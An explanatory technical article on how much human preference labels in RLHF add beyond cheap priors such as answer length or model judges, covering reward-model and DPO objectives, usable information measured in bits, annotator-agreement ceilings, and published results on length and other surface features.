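# How Much Human Preference Labels Add Beyond Cheap Priors

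## What a preference label is and how it shapes a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's choices between answers. A person reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one, and the record of that choice is a preference label. Developers collect thousands of these labels, use them to fit a model that scores answers, and then train the language model to write answers that score well. OpenAI set the standard procedure in 2022 with its InstructGPT model, and the method became famous with ChatGPT at the end of that year. Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book (2026), describes three kinds of training that now follow pretraining: imitation of example answers, training on preferences, which includes RLHF, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

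Human labels are expensive. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of that book, Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 with a labelling company as one of the smaller ones. But the length or layout of the two answers might have been enough to predict some of the labels, and a pretrained language model might have predicted others. How much human labels add to such predictions depends partly on what happens to the labels after they are collected.

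### One prompt, two answers

A language model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a vast body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The RLHF Book gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a note on the calendar for 2009.

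Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with most of this by training the model to imitate example answers. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts with written demonstrations (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). After SFT, a model writes responses that look like answers, but two attempts at the same prompt can differ a good deal in quality. Preference labels are used to train the model toward the better ones.

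*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reproduces its instructions to annotators, which include a typical pair of answers. The prompt is to describe photosynthesis, how light intensity affects it, and how plants have adapted. One answer lists the two stages of the process by number, covers low and high light in separate bullet points, and ends with a paragraph on adaptations. The other gives much the same information in three short, plain paragraphs. The label marks the long, formatted answer as slightly better. The written reason is that both answers are correct, but the winner has better style and formatting and gives additional facts.

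A single label may combine the judgments of several people. For this dataset, three to five annotators separately judged each pair on a scale from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better", with no option for a tie. Wang and colleagues averaged the three scores closest to each other. They discarded the 10% of pairs on which even those three scores were far apart, and excluded pairs whose average rounded to zero from training. InstructGPT's labellers produced comparisons faster by ranking four to nine answers at a time, since a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Any two of them agreed on about 73% of comparisons, so a single label is a noisy record even of what labellers in general would choose.

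### From labels to a changed model

The next step is to train a reward model, which reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, the score $r(x,y)$. It usually starts as a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

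The left side is the probability that a person picks $y_1$ over $y_2$. It depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of one gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

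If the reward model scores the formatted photosynthesis answer two points above the other answer, the pair contributes a loss of 0.13. If it scores it two points below, the loss is 2.13. The formula doesn't include the annotator's reasons, so the model can lower its loss by rewarding any feature that separates chosen from rejected answers across the dataset, whether that is accuracy or the number of bullet points.

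Then comes the training of the policy, the language model whose answers the developers want to improve. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which raises the policy's reward in small steps. The policy writes a fresh answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts at this stage, none with a human label attached. Human judgment therefore reaches the policy only through whatever the reward model has generalised from the labelled pairs. The full objective is

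$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The second term, the KL penalty, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the SFT model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it was trained on.

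This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The ideal policy is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward; $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. If the starting model gives two answers equal probability and their rewards differ by one point, the answer with the higher reward becomes about seven times as likely as the other when $\beta = 0.5$, and about 22,000 times as likely when $\beta = 0.1$. Small, steady differences in reward can therefore turn into large differences in behaviour. If part of the reward is in effect a bonus for length, the exponential magnifies that part too.

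Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward and put the result into the Bradley–Terry formula. The awkward term $Z(x)$ cancels, because both answers share a prompt. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on labelled pairs without a separate reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

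Each fraction divides an answer's current probability by its probability at the start of training. The loss falls when the chosen answer's fraction rises relative to the rejected answer's, and the gradient is largest for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order.

Researchers usually measure whether this training has helped by reporting a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. A win rate of 50% means no difference. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to compare each model with a fixed SFT model. Many later experiments use a simulated judge, a model that stands in for human raters. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used one in *A Long Way to Go* and warned that it might be biased towards length. This matters for measuring what preference labels add, because if the judge shares a bias with the training labels, a model that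 learns the bias will appear to have improved.

### What comes along with the label

According to Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, a preference dataset must contain at least a prompt, two responses, and an annotation of which response won. Only the annotation is the label. The prompt, the responses, and the choice of which models or people write them can each teach the policy something even when the label is worthless.

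The prompts determine what the policy practises. Training on Korean prompts gives it practice in Korean, regardless of who labels the pairs. The policy can also learn by imitating the answers. When no SFT model exists for a dataset, Rafailov and colleagues first train the reference model to imitate the chosen answers, then apply DPO. If a stronger model wrote the answers, the imitation step should help even if the "chosen" labels were assigned at random.

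DPO itself would get nothing from a coin toss, at least in theory. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove that the policy with the lowest DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions from which the chosen and the rejected answers come. (The proof assumes that the two are independent draws.) Random labels make the distributions identical, the ratio is one everywhere, and the policy stays where it was. But the ratio can also be far from one without anybody having compared two answers. Pan and colleagues consider a simplified case in which the chosen answers are a fixed, high-quality set and the policy itself keeps generating the rejected ones. Training then reduces to SFT on the chosen answers.

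The choice of writers matters for the same reason. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application of RLHF to Reddit posts, compared summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, human-written references and various baselines. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a collection of over 40,000 human-labelled pairs, draws on 17 models and always pairs answers from two different ones. When one model is much better than the other, knowing which one wrote each answer makes the label much easier to predict. For this reason, the recipe in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) uses no judge. It pairs answers from seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 Instruct in all 21 combinations and marks the larger model's answer as chosen.

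Labels can also come from how someone built the pair. Lambert gives the example of a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. A developer generates one poem with that constraint in the prompt and one without it, and the first is automatically the chosen answer. The label comes from a rule that a person devised, without anyone judging the poems.

When a model improves after training on human-labelled pairs, the improvement alone doesn't show that the labels caused it. To isolate the labels' effect, a comparison must keep the prompts and answers fixed and change only which answer is marked as preferred.

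### Guessing the label without asking

A cheap prior is any rule for guessing a preference label without asking a person. The two kinds are surface priors and model priors. A surface prior uses the visible form of the answers, meaning their length, their lists and headings, and how readable or fluent they are. "Pick the longer one" is a surface prior, and it takes one line of code. A model prior uses what a pretrained language model has learned about good answers. The simplest way to do this is to show a model both answers and ask which is better. Another is to have the model rate each answer and then compare the ratings. In UltraFeedback, a dataset that Wang and colleagues describe, GPT-4 rated four answers to each prompt on four qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness. Other researchers later turned the ratings into pairs by marking the answer with the highest average as chosen and one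 of the other three, picked at random, as rejected. "Pick the larger model's answer" is also a model prior, since it relies on what the larger model has learned.

A prior is "cheap" if getting one more label from it costs little. People wrote the text that pretrained models learn from, and a chat model used as a judge has usually had preference training of its own. A model prior therefore already contains some human judgment, and the open question is whether new human labels add to it.

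Surface priors raise a different difficulty, most obviously with length, which can reflect quality or act as a shortcut. Singhal and colleagues allow that optimising for length may be legitimate, since a longer answer may be more informative. The winning photosynthesis answer was longer partly because it explained more. Lambert, in *Beyond "Just Style"*, an appendix to the same textbook, adds that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people evaluating them quickly, which sounds much more like a shortcut. The official rules discourage length for its own sake. Under both sets of HelpSteer guidelines, annotators should prefer the shorter answer when two are otherwise tied, and OpenAI's instructions for its final evaluations count "overly long or rambling answers" against helpfulness. The HelpSteer guidelines do, however, explicitly reward good formatting.

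The same guidelines contain a pair on which the length rule fails. The prompt is a request for four ways to increase the emission of oxygen, with lower-case letters starting from D as item markers. The longer answer uses capitals and gets respiration wrong, and it is rated much worse. The annotators' explanations don't settle the matter either. Wang and colleagues searched the written reasons in HelpSteer3-Preference for keywords and found words about correctness in 49% and words about verbosity in 31%. But their verbosity list includes "detailed" and "thorough", which could equally be praise for content.

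A reward model may also learn something other than the annotator's reason for choosing an answer. An annotator may choose the photosynthesis answer for its extra facts, while a reward model trained on thousands of such choices learns mainly to score longer answers higher. In that case the annotator's preference was real, and training introduced the shortcut. A taste for style may itself be a real preference, and calling a feature "surface" does not settle whether it is.

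### Three forms of the question

What human judgment adds can be asked of the labels, of the reward, or of the finished model.

For the labels, the question is what share of their information, counted in bits, remains after a cheap prior has made its guess. For the reward, it is how much of the rise in the policy's average score comes from traits, such as length, that a cheap prior would have rewarded just as well. To test the effect on the model's behaviour, one can train two copies of the same starting model on the same prompts and answers, one with human labels and one with a cheap prior's guesses, then compare how differently they write and which one a judge prefers.

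These shares can differ. Length might predict the labels only a little better than chance but still be the easiest pattern for the reward model to learn and the policy to exploit, in which case most of the reward gain could come from longer answers. Conversely, a few hundred labels on rare prompts, such as requests for medical advice where the careful answer is the short one, would barely change how well length predicts labels across the whole dataset, but they could still determine how the model responds to requests for medical advice.

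## How to measure what a label adds, in bits

Accuracy is the familiar measure of how much of a preference label a cheap prior could have supplied. Information theory offers another unit, the bit. One bit is what a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the two responses being compared appear in random order, the first is as likely to win as the second, so the preference label contains one bit.

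### Entropy and the reward model's loss

Entropy extends this to questions whose outcome is partly known in advance. For a label $Y$ that takes the value $y$ with probability $p(y)$, it is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 p(y)$$

When there are two outcomes, with probabilities $a$ and $1-a$, the entropy depends only on $a$ and is written $H(a)$. An even split gives 1 bit, a 70:30 split gives 0.88 bits, a 90:10 split gives 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome gives 0 bits.

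Cross-entropy applies the same idea to a predictor. The predictor's loss on a pair is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. A coin toss gives each answer a 50% chance, so its loss is one bit per label. A predictor that gives one answer a 75% chance has a loss of 0.42 bits when that answer is chosen and 2 bits when it isn't. The cross-entropy is the average loss over held-out pairs, which are pairs not used to fit the predictor. One bit minus the cross-entropy is the average information about each label that the predictor supplies.

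The reward-model loss in the previous section is a cross-entropy in natural logarithms, so dividing it by $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ converts it to bits. A reward model that gives every answer the same score has a loss of 0.693, or exactly one bit. On the photosynthesis pair, scoring the formatted answer two points ahead produced a loss of 0.13, which is 0.18 bits, so the model supplied 0.82 bits of that label. Scoring it two points behind produced a loss of 3.07 bits, about two bits worse than giving both answers the same score.

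### Information that a given model can use

Shannon's mutual information is the drop in the label's entropy once an ideal observer knows the input, $H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$. This observer has unlimited computing power, unlike a reward model. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepting an opponent's coded messages. By Shannon's measure, the coded messages contain as much information about the opponent's plans as the decoded ones, because someone with infinite computation could break the code. In practice, nobody can use the information while it is still in code.

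Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of models that the observer may use, such as one network with every possible setting of its weights:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\big], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big]$$

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$$

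Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that model $f$ gives to the true label after reading $X$, $\varnothing$ is an empty input, and "inf" is the lowest value that any model in the family can reach. The difference $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the usable information, which equals mutual information if the family contains every function. It is never negative, provided the family includes models that ignore their input. Unlike mutual information, it can grow through computation alone. For example, decoding a message makes more of its information usable, and giving a small model a word count can do the same, even though the model already had the words.

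To find what the text adds beyond length, one might measure the usable information in each and subtract. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, explain why this goes wrong. Suppose length predicts the label on most pairs, and factual accuracy helps only on the few where length fails. Accuracy alone would then supply fewer bits than length alone. The subtraction would come out negative, although accuracy contributes something that length lacks. Their remedy is to give the second predictor both inputs. With $B$ as the baseline feature, conditional usable information is

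$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y\mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid B, X)$$

For a preference dataset, the calculation requires training two predictors. The first uses only the difference in length between the two answers, and the second also uses the full text of the prompt and answers. Suppose their held-out losses are 0.680 and 0.620 in natural logarithms. In bits these are 0.981 and 0.894, so length supplies 0.019 bits and the text adds another 0.087. The same procedure works for a model prior if $B$ is the probability that an untrained judge gives to each answer. The result then measures how much information the human labels contain beyond the judge's probabilities, to the extent that the second predictor can extract it.

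The loss of a reward model selected for accuracy may understate what the model has learned. In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022) trained four language models for ten passes over SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. By the tenth pass, accuracy on held-out examples was only slightly below its peak, but the estimated usable information was at its lowest for all four models. The models began assigning lower probabilities to correct labels long before they began predicting wrong ones.

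Measuring small effects also takes large test sets. A rule that is right on 55.7% of pairs supplies about 0.009 bits. With 1,000 held-out pairs, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.005 bits, more than half the effect. With 10,000 pairs, it falls to 0.0016 bits.

### Tests on preference datasets

In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) turned these formulas into ten pass-or-fail tests for datasets. Each test compares an amount of usable information with a tolerance of 0.01 bits. One test checks whether a feature predicts the label, and another checks whether the text still helps predict the label once the feature is known.

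Zhang and colleagues ran all the length tests on SHP, which infers preferences from Reddit upvotes. They also ran two of them on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH dataset, for which crowdworkers chose between two model-written replies. The predictive family was T5-base, a small language model from Google. To remove length as a clue, they repeated the shorter answer until it was as long as the other.

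| Usable information about the label, in bits | SHP (upvotes) | HH-helpful (crowdworkers) |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.117 | not reported |
| Length difference alone | 0.066 | 0.037 |
| Full text, once length is known | 0.069 | 0.079 |
| Text with lengths equalised | 0.031 | not reported |
| Full text, once the equalised text is known | 0.073 | not reported |

All of these numbers are small. On SNLI, the full text gave T5-base 0.969 bits, more than eight times as much as on SHP. It is much harder to predict which answer people prefer than whether one sentence follows from another.

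On HH-helpful, where annotators made the choices, length supplies 0.037 of the 0.116 bits that T5-base gets from length and text together, or about a third. The other two thirds of the usable information is beyond what length, the simplest surface prior, provides. On SHP, length supplies about half. Word rarity supplies much less, only 0.006 bits on SHP, which is below the tolerance, though it exceeds the tolerance on a few specialist forums such as *askscience*.

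These amounts depend on T5-base as much as on the datasets. A stronger model might extract more information from the text beyond length, which would reduce length's share. The equalised text is also an imperfect control, since a model could use the repetition to infer which answer had been shorter.

### Which feature gets the credit

On SHP, length supplies 0.066 bits and the text then adds 0.069, for a total of 0.135, but the text alone supplies only 0.117. For an ideal observer the two totals would match, because anyone who has the text can count its words. T5-base seems to gain from receiving the count directly. Length's share of the 0.135 bits is 49% if it is counted first, but only 13% (0.018 bits) if it is counted after the text.

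Estimation error makes the problem worse. The equalised text supplies 0.031 bits and the original text then adds 0.073, for a total of 0.104. The original text alone supplies 0.117, and a well-fitted model with both versions should do at least as well. The shortfall of 0.013 bits is larger than the tolerance used to decide whether a dataset passes.

The order of the features would matter even with perfect estimates, because features of good answers tend to occur together. Suppose that in 80% of pairs the longer answer also contains more facts, and annotators choose it 75% of the time. In the other 20%, one answer is longer and the other has more facts, and annotators choose each half the time. Length alone then predicts 70% of choices and supplies 0.119 bits, as does the number of facts alone. Together they supply 0.151 bits, so whichever feature is added second contributes only 0.032. Length's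 share is 79% if it is added first and 21% if it is added second. Averaging the two orders gives 50%, but that is a convention for dividing shared credit and doesn't show what the annotators cared about.

To measure what labels add beyond a prior, the prior must be credited first with all the information it shares with other features. The remainder is therefore a cautious estimate of the human contribution. In the example, length and facts share 0.086 bits, which are credited to length even if every annotator was reading for facts.

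### Turning published accuracies into bits

Many papers report a predictor's accuracy but not its held-out loss. When the labels are balanced, accuracy still gives a lower bound. Take a rule that is right with frequency $a$, and have it state probability $a$ for its guess every time. Its cost is $-\log_2 a$ on the pairs it gets right and $-\log_2(1-a)$ on the rest, which averages to $H(a)$. The rule's input therefore supplies at least

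$$1 - H(a) \text{ bits.}$$

Fano's inequality leads to the same bound. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) states the inequality in this form: the entropy remaining in a label with $K$ possible values is at most $H(e) + e\log_2(K-1)$, where $e$ is the predictor's error rate. With two values, the second term is zero.

Singhal and colleagues reported the accuracy of always choosing the longer answer and the accuracy of a trained reward model on three datasets, which are the two figures needed for a comparison. Only the WebGPT labels come from human annotators. The Stack labels come from upvotes on technical questions, and the RLCD labels follow from the prompts used to generate good and bad answers.

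| Dataset | Length rule | Reward model | Length, bits | Reward model, bits | Length's share of accuracy above chance | Length's share in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.009 | 0.039 | 50% | 24% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.027 | 0.119 | 48% | 23% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.050 | 0.278 | 44% | 18% |

The second-to-last column is the above-chance share, which is a predictor's accuracy minus 50%, divided by the same figure for a stronger predictor. For WebGPT, the length rule is 5.7 points above chance and the reward model is 11.5 points above, so the share is about half. In bits, the length rule provides about a quarter as much information as the reward model.

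The gap comes from the shape of the entropy curve near an even split. For a small margin $d$ above chance,

$$1 - H\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}+d\right) \approx \frac{2}{\ln 2}\,d^2 \approx 2.9\,d^2$$

so half the margin is worth a quarter of the bits. Accuracy is the natural unit for someone who wants to know how often a guess will be right. Bits are better for adding up evidence, because independent weak clues contribute almost separately. Four independent clues as weak as length on WebGPT would together supply nearly four times as many bits as one, which is about what the reward model extracts.

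The choice of unit affects any claim that a set of features explains "most" of a preference dataset. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026) reports that, in seven datasets, a few interpretable features account for most of the signal that opaque models pick up. In general, a predictor with 60% of another's margin above chance may have only about 36% of its bits.

The shares in bits are rough because each is a ratio of two lower bounds. Predictors with the same 70% accuracy can yield different amounts of information. One that is 70% sure of every pair yields 0.119 bits, while one that is certain, and right, on 40% of pairs and guesses at random on the rest yields 0.40 bits. The length rule has the same problem because it treats a gap of 200 words like a gap of five, though the larger gap may be a much stronger clue. Held-out losses would resolve this uncertainty.

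The bound is still useful for comparing model families. The estimate with T5-base was 0.0247 bits for UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels. Zhang and colleagues also used DPO to train Mistral-7B, a larger model, on the same dataset. The reward computed from the change in its probabilities ranked the chosen answer first on 72% of held-out pairs, which implies at least 0.15 bits, about six times the T5-base estimate.

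### The noise ceiling

No predictor can supply the whole bit in a preference label, because people disagree. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time, which means the best possible model would predict one labeller's choices somewhere between 73% and 84% of the time.

For each pair of answers, let $p$ be the probability that a randomly chosen rater picks the more popular one. The best way to predict a rater's choice is to always name the popular answer, which is right with probability $p$. Inoshita defines the ceiling by the lowest possible error on an item, which is one minus the probability of its most likely label. Two raters who choose independently agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, since they can both pick the popular answer or both pick the other.

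It helps to write $m = 2p - 1$ for the majority's margin, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity. Averaging over all pairs gives

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1+\mathbb{E}[m^2]}{2}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = \frac{1+\mathbb{E}[m]}{2}$$

Agreement of 73% means that $\mathbb{E}[m^2] = 0.46$. Since $m$ lies between 0 and 1, $m^2$ is at most $m$, so $\mathbb{E}[m]$ is at least 0.46 and the ceiling is at least 73%. The average of a square is also at least the square of the average, so $\mathbb{E}[m]$ is at most $\sqrt{0.46} \approx 0.678$ and the ceiling is at most 84%.

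Real datasets could in principle reach either end of the range. If raters are unanimous on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the other 54%, the best predictor is right on all of the first group and half of the second, or 73% overall. If raters split 84 to 16 on every pair, the best predictor is right 84% of the time.

The dataset with unanimity on 46% of pairs has a lower accuracy ceiling than the one with a uniform 84:16 split, but a higher information ceiling. Unanimity on 46% of pairs makes 0.46 bits predictable, compared with only 0.36 for the uniform split.

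The ceiling exceeds the agreement rate because a model can predict the most common answer every time, while a person sometimes gives a different one. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed this in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* by simulating two annotators who followed the same probabilistic rule. A simple model trained on 1,000 of their labels scored 0.67 against the annotators on F1, a common measure of accuracy, while the annotators scored 0.58 against each other.

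The ceiling for a given dataset is hard to estimate because most datasets have only a few judgments per pair. Inoshita tried several estimators on comments that people had sorted into seven emotion classes, with an average of 3.4 annotators per comment. The estimates of the lowest possible error ranged from 26% to 39%, so the same classifier could look close to the ceiling or far below it, depending on the estimator.

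In *TASTE* (2026), a preference dataset for graphic design, five raters judged each pair. The reported human ceiling is 74.1%, the average share of raters on the majority's side. With a panel this small, raters tossing coins would average 69% on that measure, because at least three of the five always agree. A short test also adds random error. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) considers a 100-item test whose labels have a certainty of 60%, where accuracy has a 97% chance of falling between 50% and 70%.

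The ceiling depends on what is being predicted. The averaged HelpSteer labels, for example, should be more predictable than one person's choice. Knowing which rater made a choice could also raise the ceiling if that rater has steady tastes. If each pair has a true better answer that raters see imperfectly, the raters' own accuracy has a different limit. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that if raters tend to be right on the same items, their average accuracy is at most the square root of their mean agreement. For a large panel with 73% agreement, that limit is about 85%.

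A prior's share can also be measured against the ceiling. Suppose the length rule predicts 60% of labels, a reward model predicts 70%, and two raters agree 73% of the time. The length rule then supplies at least 0.029 bits. If it supplies exactly that much, its share is 3% of the full bit, 6–8% of the 0.36 to 0.46 bits that any predictor could supply, and 24% of the reward model's lower bound. The remaining 0.54 to 0.64 bits come from differences between raters or from one rater's inconsistency. No prior could predict them, but a model trained to answer everyone the same way can't use them either.

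### Bits in the labels and changes in the model

Removing preference labels can change the trained model a good deal while barely affecting how accurately it predicts preferences. Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with DPO on SHP, then repeated the training without the pairs in which one answer was more than twice as long as the other. This cut the data from 199,000 pairs to 110,000. Accuracy on held-out preferences fell by 0.11 percentage points, while the model's average answer length fell from 109 words to 57.

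Some labels may make the trained policy worse. In the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dataset, Zhang and colleagues dropped the pairs whose labels T5-base predicted worse with the answers than without them, which left 35,000 of 43,000 pairs. A policy trained on these gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one on 64.6% of held-out pairs, compared with 60.4% when trained on all the pairs and 60.7% when the same number were dropped at random. The researchers inspected eight of the labels that T5-base predicted worst, and judged three to be wrong and three ambiguous.

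However, such a filter can't distinguish mistaken labels from correct ones that a small model gets wrong. Those correct labels are what human judgment adds to a model prior. On UltraFeedback, the same filter removed almost half of the pairs, and the accuracy of the implied reward fell from 72.4% to 71.0%.

A reward model's scores can also correlate with a feature more strongly than the labels do. On WebGPT, the longer answer wins only 55.7% of the time, but Singhal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between length and reward across answers to the same prompt.

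Even a perfect reading of the labels has a limited effect if the policy may not move far from its starting point. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study this limit in a simplified model where the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

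$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence from the starting policy, and $p$ is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound is the same for consistent labels and for noisy Bradley–Terry labels, even though noise removes information quickly (reversing a random quarter of perfectly consistent labels would leave only 0.19 bits in each). In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the simulated judge and up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape explained 97–99% of the variation in reward.

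If every answer is relevant to every prompt, the logarithm is about 9.9 for 10,000 comparisons. Collecting ten times as many labels would not raise the bound with a KL budget of 5, but would raise it by 11% with a budget of 20.

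## How well surface features predict which answer people choose

Choosing the longer answer agrees with the preference label about 70% of the time on one dataset and about 52% on another. These figures are from *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024), which tested a handful of simple rules on four datasets. How well surface features predict the label therefore depends heavily on who wrote the answers, who judged them and how the answers were paired.

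### Simple rules on four datasets

Each rule predicts which of two answers people prefer, or makes no prediction if the answers are too similar. The length rule picks the longer answer. The readability rule picks the answer that is harder to read, because chosen answers were harder to read on average in all four datasets. It measures this with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is computed from counts of words, sentences and syllables. Other rules pick the answer with less varied vocabulary, a more positive tone, or more numerals. For the phrase rule, GPT-4 proposed text patterns, and the researchers kept those that were at least 10% more frequent in either the chosen or the rejected answers.

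HH-RLHF is the full Anthropic dataset, including both the helpfulness and harmlessness parts. MT-Bench has about 3,300 judgments, mostly by graduate students, of answers from six models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The other two are versions of UltraFeedback. One takes its labels from GPT-4's overall scores, and the other from GPT-4's averaged ratings.

| Rule | HH-RLHF | MT-Bench | UltraFeedback, overall score | UltraFeedback, averaged ratings |
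|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 52.4% | 70.0% | 57.0% | 67.4% |
| Harder to read | 52.7% | 60.5% | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Less varied vocabulary | 53.7% | 61.7% | 53.9% | 63.9% |
| More positive tone | 52.4% | 59.4% | 55.1% | 55.9% |
| More numerals | 53.3% | 63.5% | 61.4% | 71.7% |
| Typical phrases | 54.4% | 58.5% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| All rules combined | 53.0% | 67.8% | 56.6% | 64.5% |

The single-rule figures exclude pairs for which the rule made no prediction. The length rule makes a prediction for 89–95% of pairs, but the numeral rule does so for only 7% of pairs in HH-RLHF. Hauptvogel and colleagues combined the rules using Snorkel, a program that weights each rule by its estimated accuracy. The combined figures are for held-out pairs, except on MT-Bench, where they come from the pairs used for calibration and may be slightly too high.

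On MT-Bench, the combination predicts people's choices no better than length alone. One likely reason is that several of the rules measure length indirectly. The vocabulary score divides the number of different words by the total number of words, so it falls as an answer grows and common words recur. A longer answer can also contain more numerals.

None of the rules measures factual accuracy. For an HH-RLHF prompt asking what year Nebraska joined the union, the combined rules ranked the reply "What year?" above the correct answer, "1867".

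An accuracy of 53% implies a minimum of only about 0.003 bits per label. The previous section's 0.037 bits for length came from the helpfulness part alone, and from a model that could use the size of the length gap. In the harmlessness part, annotators may well prefer a short refusal to a long set of dangerous instructions. If so, pooling the two parts would hide some of what length can predict in each.

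### When length stands in for the better model

MT-Bench compares models of unequal strength, and this could explain why length does so well there. Suppose the stronger of two models wins 75% of the time and writes the longer answer in 90% of pairs, and that length itself makes no difference to the raters. The length rule is then right on

$$0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.70$$

of the pairs. It matches the MT-Bench figure although no rater cares about length. Hauptvogel and colleagues did not test this possibility, and noted only that MT-Bench is much smaller than HH-RLHF.

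PRISM, a public collection of rated conversations, makes it possible to separate the two effects. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 answers that 1,396 people rated from 1 to 100. In the first turn of each conversation, up to four of 21 models answered the same prompt. The researchers measured twelve features of each answer. Seven were meant to match qualities that a survey had asked participants about, such as relevance and safety. The other five were length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, praise of the user, and refusals or disclaimers.

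| What the regression includes | Share of rating variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which model wrote the answer, and its position on screen | 19.5% |
| The same, plus the seven survey-related features | 22.6% |
| The same, plus the five other features | 23.1% |
| The same, plus all twelve features | 25.6% |

These are shares of the variation among answers to the same prompt. Model identity and position explain about three times as much of it as the twelve features explain when added afterwards. The features' share would probably be larger if they were added first.

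Length has the strongest association with ratings of any feature, even after the regression accounts for which model wrote the answer. An extra standard deviation of length goes with a rating 5.56 points higher. The figure is 3.69 points for relevance to the prompt, 1.93 for lists and headings, and −2.14 for refusals or disclaimers. By comparison, the gap between a person's highest and lowest rating in a conversation was typically 52 points.

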